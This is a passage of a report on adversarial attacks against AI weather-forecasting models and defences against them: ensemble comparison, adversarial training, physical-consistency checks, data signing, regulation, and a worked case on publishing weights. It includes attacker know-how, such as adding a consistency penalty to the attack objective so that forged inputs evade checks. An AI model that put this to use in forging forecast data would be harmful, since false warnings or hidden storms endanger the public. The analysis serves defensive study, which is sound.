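A bigger weakness is that the AI and physics-based ensembles in NOAA's hybrid start from the same set of slightly varied states (NOAA, 2025). Forged data that survive assimilation can therefore reach all 62 members. Comparing the two ensembles should expose an attack that exploits a quirk of the AI model, but it could miss one that exploits a real instability in the atmosphere. FuXi's perturbations exploited such an instability when they moved a typhoon in a physics-based model.

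A service could also run its AI model from another centre's analysis, which takes only minutes. The centres use many of the same satellites but process the measurements differently, so a forgery designed for one analysis might have less effect on the other. Researchers would need to test how much the effect shrinks.

### Combining dissimilar models

An attacker who has the weights of several models can attack them all at once by adding up their gradients. How well this works depends on how similar the gradients are. For n models with gradients of equal length, let c be the similarity between any two, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the effects are proportional to the size of the perturbation, the best joint attack achieves this fraction of what it could do to one model alone:

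√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

| Models | Similarity (c) | Effect on each model | Perturbation needed for full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 71% | 1.4 times as large |
| 10 | 0 | 32% | 3.2 times as large |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 times as large |
| 10 | 0.5 | 74% | 1.3 times as large |

Two unrelated models therefore protect a forecast slightly better than ten that are half alike (c = 0.5). At that level of similarity, the effect never falls below 71%, however many models the service adds.

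In this simplified picture, a perturbation designed for one model keeps a fraction c of its effect when applied to another. The transfer experiments suggest that c is about 0.5 between GenCast and GraphCast for rainfall, and about 0.34 between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. It is probably much higher among NOAA's 31 sets of AI weights.

Most of the leading AI models were trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, which may give them common weaknesses. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 119-88* (2025) describes a bill that would direct NOAA to develop its own training datasets within four years. The committee wanted to modernise American forecasting, which it said depended heavily on ECMWF's datasets. Training some models on a different reanalysis might also make it harder for one attack to mislead them all, though this would help less if both reanalyses used the same measurements.

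### Training on perturbed inputs

Developers can train a model to resist attacks by attacking it during training. The procedure, adversarial training, looks for weights that

minimise the average of [ the largest error( f(X + δ), Y ) for any δ within the budget ]

where X is the starting state, δ is the perturbation and Y is the weather that followed. Before each adjustment of the weights, the procedure searches for a damaging perturbation, then adjusts the weights so that the model forecasts Y anyway.

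Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to cost too much or make forecasts worse. The cost may be manageable for some models. Running a 50-round attack before every adjustment to the model's weights would multiply the computing by about 51, raising the cost of Astra's final training run from roughly $1,800 to $92,000. A large forecasting centre could afford that, and developers in other fields often use far fewer rounds. The cost would be a more serious obstacle for GenCast, whose gradients take much more computing to calculate.

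The effect on accuracy is harder to avoid. Mahendran and colleagues compare weather models with the systems that self-driving cars use to detect people. A printed T-shirt may fool such a system, but the developer knows that the picture still shows a person and can train the system to detect one. But a small change in the atmosphere may really produce different weather. If developers trained a model to ignore every change as small as the usual error in an analysis, it would also ignore genuine measurements that show where a typhoon is going.

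Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise training only on perturbations that exploit specific faults, where the model reacts strongly but shouldn't. A developer needs a way to recognise those cases. They could start a physics-based model from the same altered state and treat its forecast as correct, but this would take a lot of computing power, and the AI model would learn any errors in the physics-based one.

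Developers can also attack a model before release to see how large a perturbation it takes to create or hide an extreme event in its forecast. Imgrund and colleagues recommend judging new models on this measure as well as on accuracy. Attacks are easier to detect when they need a larger perturbation, although this doesn't make the model safe.

### Testing inputs for physical consistency

Weather variables constrain one another, so a defender can check whether they fit together. For example, the vertical distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the average temperature of the air between them:

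distance = (R × T / g) × ln(p₁ / p₂)

R is the gas constant for dry air, T is the temperature in kelvin, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the lower and upper surfaces. At 0 °C, the 1,000 and 500 hPa surfaces are about 5,540 m apart, and each extra degree adds about 20 m. If an attacker raises this layer's temperature in the data without raising its upper surface, the temperature and height no longer match.

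Checking whether the heights of two pressure surfaces match the temperature of the air between them would expose a crude attack. The extra 430 m of height in the cyclone attack on GraphCast would require that air to be about 21 °C warmer if the lower surface stayed in place. But a temperature change of 0.07 °C, typical of the GenCast attack under the less favourable reading of its noise budget, creates a mismatch of only 1.4 m, which ordinary errors could easily hide.

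A defender could combine many such tests. *PhysXAI* (2026) proposes a system that checks AI weather models for physical errors in five areas: conservation laws, dynamics, the distribution of energy across scales, thermodynamic relationships, and consistency in space and time. It is designed to diagnose model faults, but a weather service might apply similar checks to the model's input.

An attacker who knows the checks can design around them by adding the mismatch to the quantity to minimise:

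minimise A( f(X + δ) ) + μ × mismatch²

A larger μ makes the perturbation more consistent but leaves the attacker less freedom to change the forecast. Deng and colleagues already favour perturbations that preserve natural patterns in space and time, and *Forecasting Fails* penalises sharp edges.

When data assimilation accepts a forged reading, it adjusts the surrounding temperature, wind and pressure in realistic proportions, so the analysis can be wrong but physically consistent. A service would therefore do better to compare raw measurements from different instruments before assimilation than to test only the finished analysis.

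Mahendran and colleagues also suggest monitoring input values for shifts in their distribution, for example with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares how often values of each size occur in two sets of data. The test could reveal a faulty instrument or a clumsy forgery. It is less suited to detecting an attack made of tiny changes, because such an attack depends on where the changes are, and the test ignores location.

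### Authenticating and limiting data sources

A satellite operator can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to each batch of data. The forecasting centre checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the data on the way. A valid signature can't show that the original readings were true. Someone could heat a thermometer and its false reading would still be validly signed, and a state could sign false data from its own satellite.

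Centres also have to protect the data after they arrive. ECMWF divides its data-centre networks into security zones and monitors the traffic. Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather services also hire people to look for weaknesses by simulating attacks, a practice known as red-teaming.

Signatures don't stop a dishonest operator, but a centre could exclude data from operators it doesn't trust. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that military and space users rely only on trusted sources, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. They count 49 satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European agencies and three by Chinese agencies. A European centre that trusted only European satellites would lose most of its satellite data. If it also trusted American satellites, it would lose far fewer, though the count doesn't show how useful each satellite is.

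A gentler option is to give doubtful data less weight. In the one-thermometer example, doubling the assumed instrument error to 4 °C cuts a reading's weight in the analysis from 0.2 to 1/17, or about 0.06. This reduces the influence of a forged reading by about 70%, but it also reduces the influence of genuine readings by the same amount.

Forecasters can also use gradients to trace a suspicious storm to its source. For small changes, a satellite's contribution to the forecast is roughly

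Σ (∂J/∂yᵢ) × (yᵢ − background)

where J is the storm's forecast strength and the yᵢ are the satellite's readings. If one operator's satellites account for nearly the whole storm, forecasters can leave them out, repeat the assimilation and see whether the storm disappears. The method could produce false alarms, since a single satellite may be the only one to see a real storm developing over a remote ocean.

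Protecting the data defends against attackers who use a surrogate model as well as those who have the real weights, and it protects physics-based models too.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's rules on attacks apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, interpret its output and notice anomalies. Article 15 requires measures against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Neither article forbids publishing the weights.

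Mahendran and colleagues say that the Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. They recommend that meteorologists adopt voluntary codes covering human oversight and cybersecurity. But the Act classifies systems mainly by use, so a company that builds a weather model into software for running an electricity grid might still have to follow the high-risk rules.

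The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two main signs to identify them: the model was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the training time gives an upper limit on the number of training operations, which is about 2 × 10²² for GraphCast, 3 × 10²² for each of Pangu-Weather's four networks, and 2 × 10²¹ for Astra.

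All of these are below the threshold, and a larger weather model still wouldn't qualify as general-purpose. The Commission says that a model trained specifically on weather patterns with 10²⁴ operations, for example, is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, apply only to general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

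American policy has also focused on other kinds of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. GraphCast was below both thresholds. In a 2024 report requested by the order, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights at that stage. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

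Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 giving the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary testing that covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, but not American open-weight models. The framework would not cover a weather model even if its developer kept the weights private. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so these details come from people who had seen or heard about it.

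The Business Software Alliance lobbied in December for continued access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are published if they target the right chokepoints. Weather models have few such chokepoints, because eight rented chips are enough to train a good one.

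The Senate bill on NOAA's training data would require the agency to plan for the free publication of certain AI weather models and data, but would let it withhold them to protect national security after consulting the Secretary of Defense. NOAA would also have to report to Congress on the risks of letting "foreign countries of concern" have American weather data, a concern about who benefits from the data rather than about attackers calculating gradients. The bill would also have NOAA and its partners develop a common way to assess AI and physics-based models, which could include tests against attacks.

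### A worked case

A hypothetical national weather service has fine-tuned the public version of AIFS on ten years of its own regional analyses. It plans to use the model for warnings and has to decide whether to publish the weights. The test results below are invented.

The service first checks its obligations. AIFS has a CC BY 4.0 licence, so the service can keep its version private or publish it, but must credit ECMWF when sharing it. If it had started from NOAA's GraphCastGFS, it could have published its version only under the same non-commercial terms. The EU's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply. Even for those models, someone who fine-tunes one becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing that trained the original model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

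Next, the service checks its training data. Mahendran and colleagues write that attacks that reconstruct training data are largely irrelevant to ECMWF, whose data are mostly public, but can matter for systems built on protected data. If the regional analyses contain secret measurements from military stations, the service should keep the weights private until it has tested the model for leaks, or retrain it without those measurements.

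The service then measures how much secrecy would help by comparing attacks designed with its own model against attacks designed with the public AIFS. For 100 past days, it designs forged readings for the instruments an outsider could plausibly reach, passes them through its data assimilation and runs its own model. The forgeries produce a false warning or hide a storm on 20 days when it designs them using its own weights, and on 16 when it uses AIFS as a surrogate. An attacker already has AIFS, so withholding the regional weights prevents only four of the 20 successes.

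The service tries other defences on the same 20 days. Comparing every forecast with ECMWF's physics-based forecast exposes eight of the attacks, twice as many as withholding the weights would prevent. Delaying publication by a year helps less than withholding the weights, because last year's regional model is a better surrogate than AIFS, and attacks built with it succeed on 18 of the 20 days.

The local instruments may need the most attention. Where stations are sparse, the background forecast tends to be less accurate, so data assimilation gives each reading more weight. If the background is typically off by 2 °C and a thermometer by 1 °C, a forged reading moves the local analysis by 0.8 of the difference between the reading and the background, four times the fraction in the earlier example. Protecting a few important stations could therefore reduce the risk considerably.

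Given these results, the service should publish the weights, with a hash so users can verify their copies. Neighbouring countries can then adapt the model and universities can test it, while the service spends its security budget on the stations and the routine comparison. The service should also warn other users that they need similar checks, especially if their software acts on the forecasts automatically.

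If the attacks designed on AIFS had succeeded on only two days instead of 16, withholding the weights would seem to prevent 18 of the 20 successes, and the service would have good reason to publish only a research version. Before relying on that result, it should repeat the test with a copy of AIFS fine-tuned on the service's published forecasts, since an attacker could make one too.
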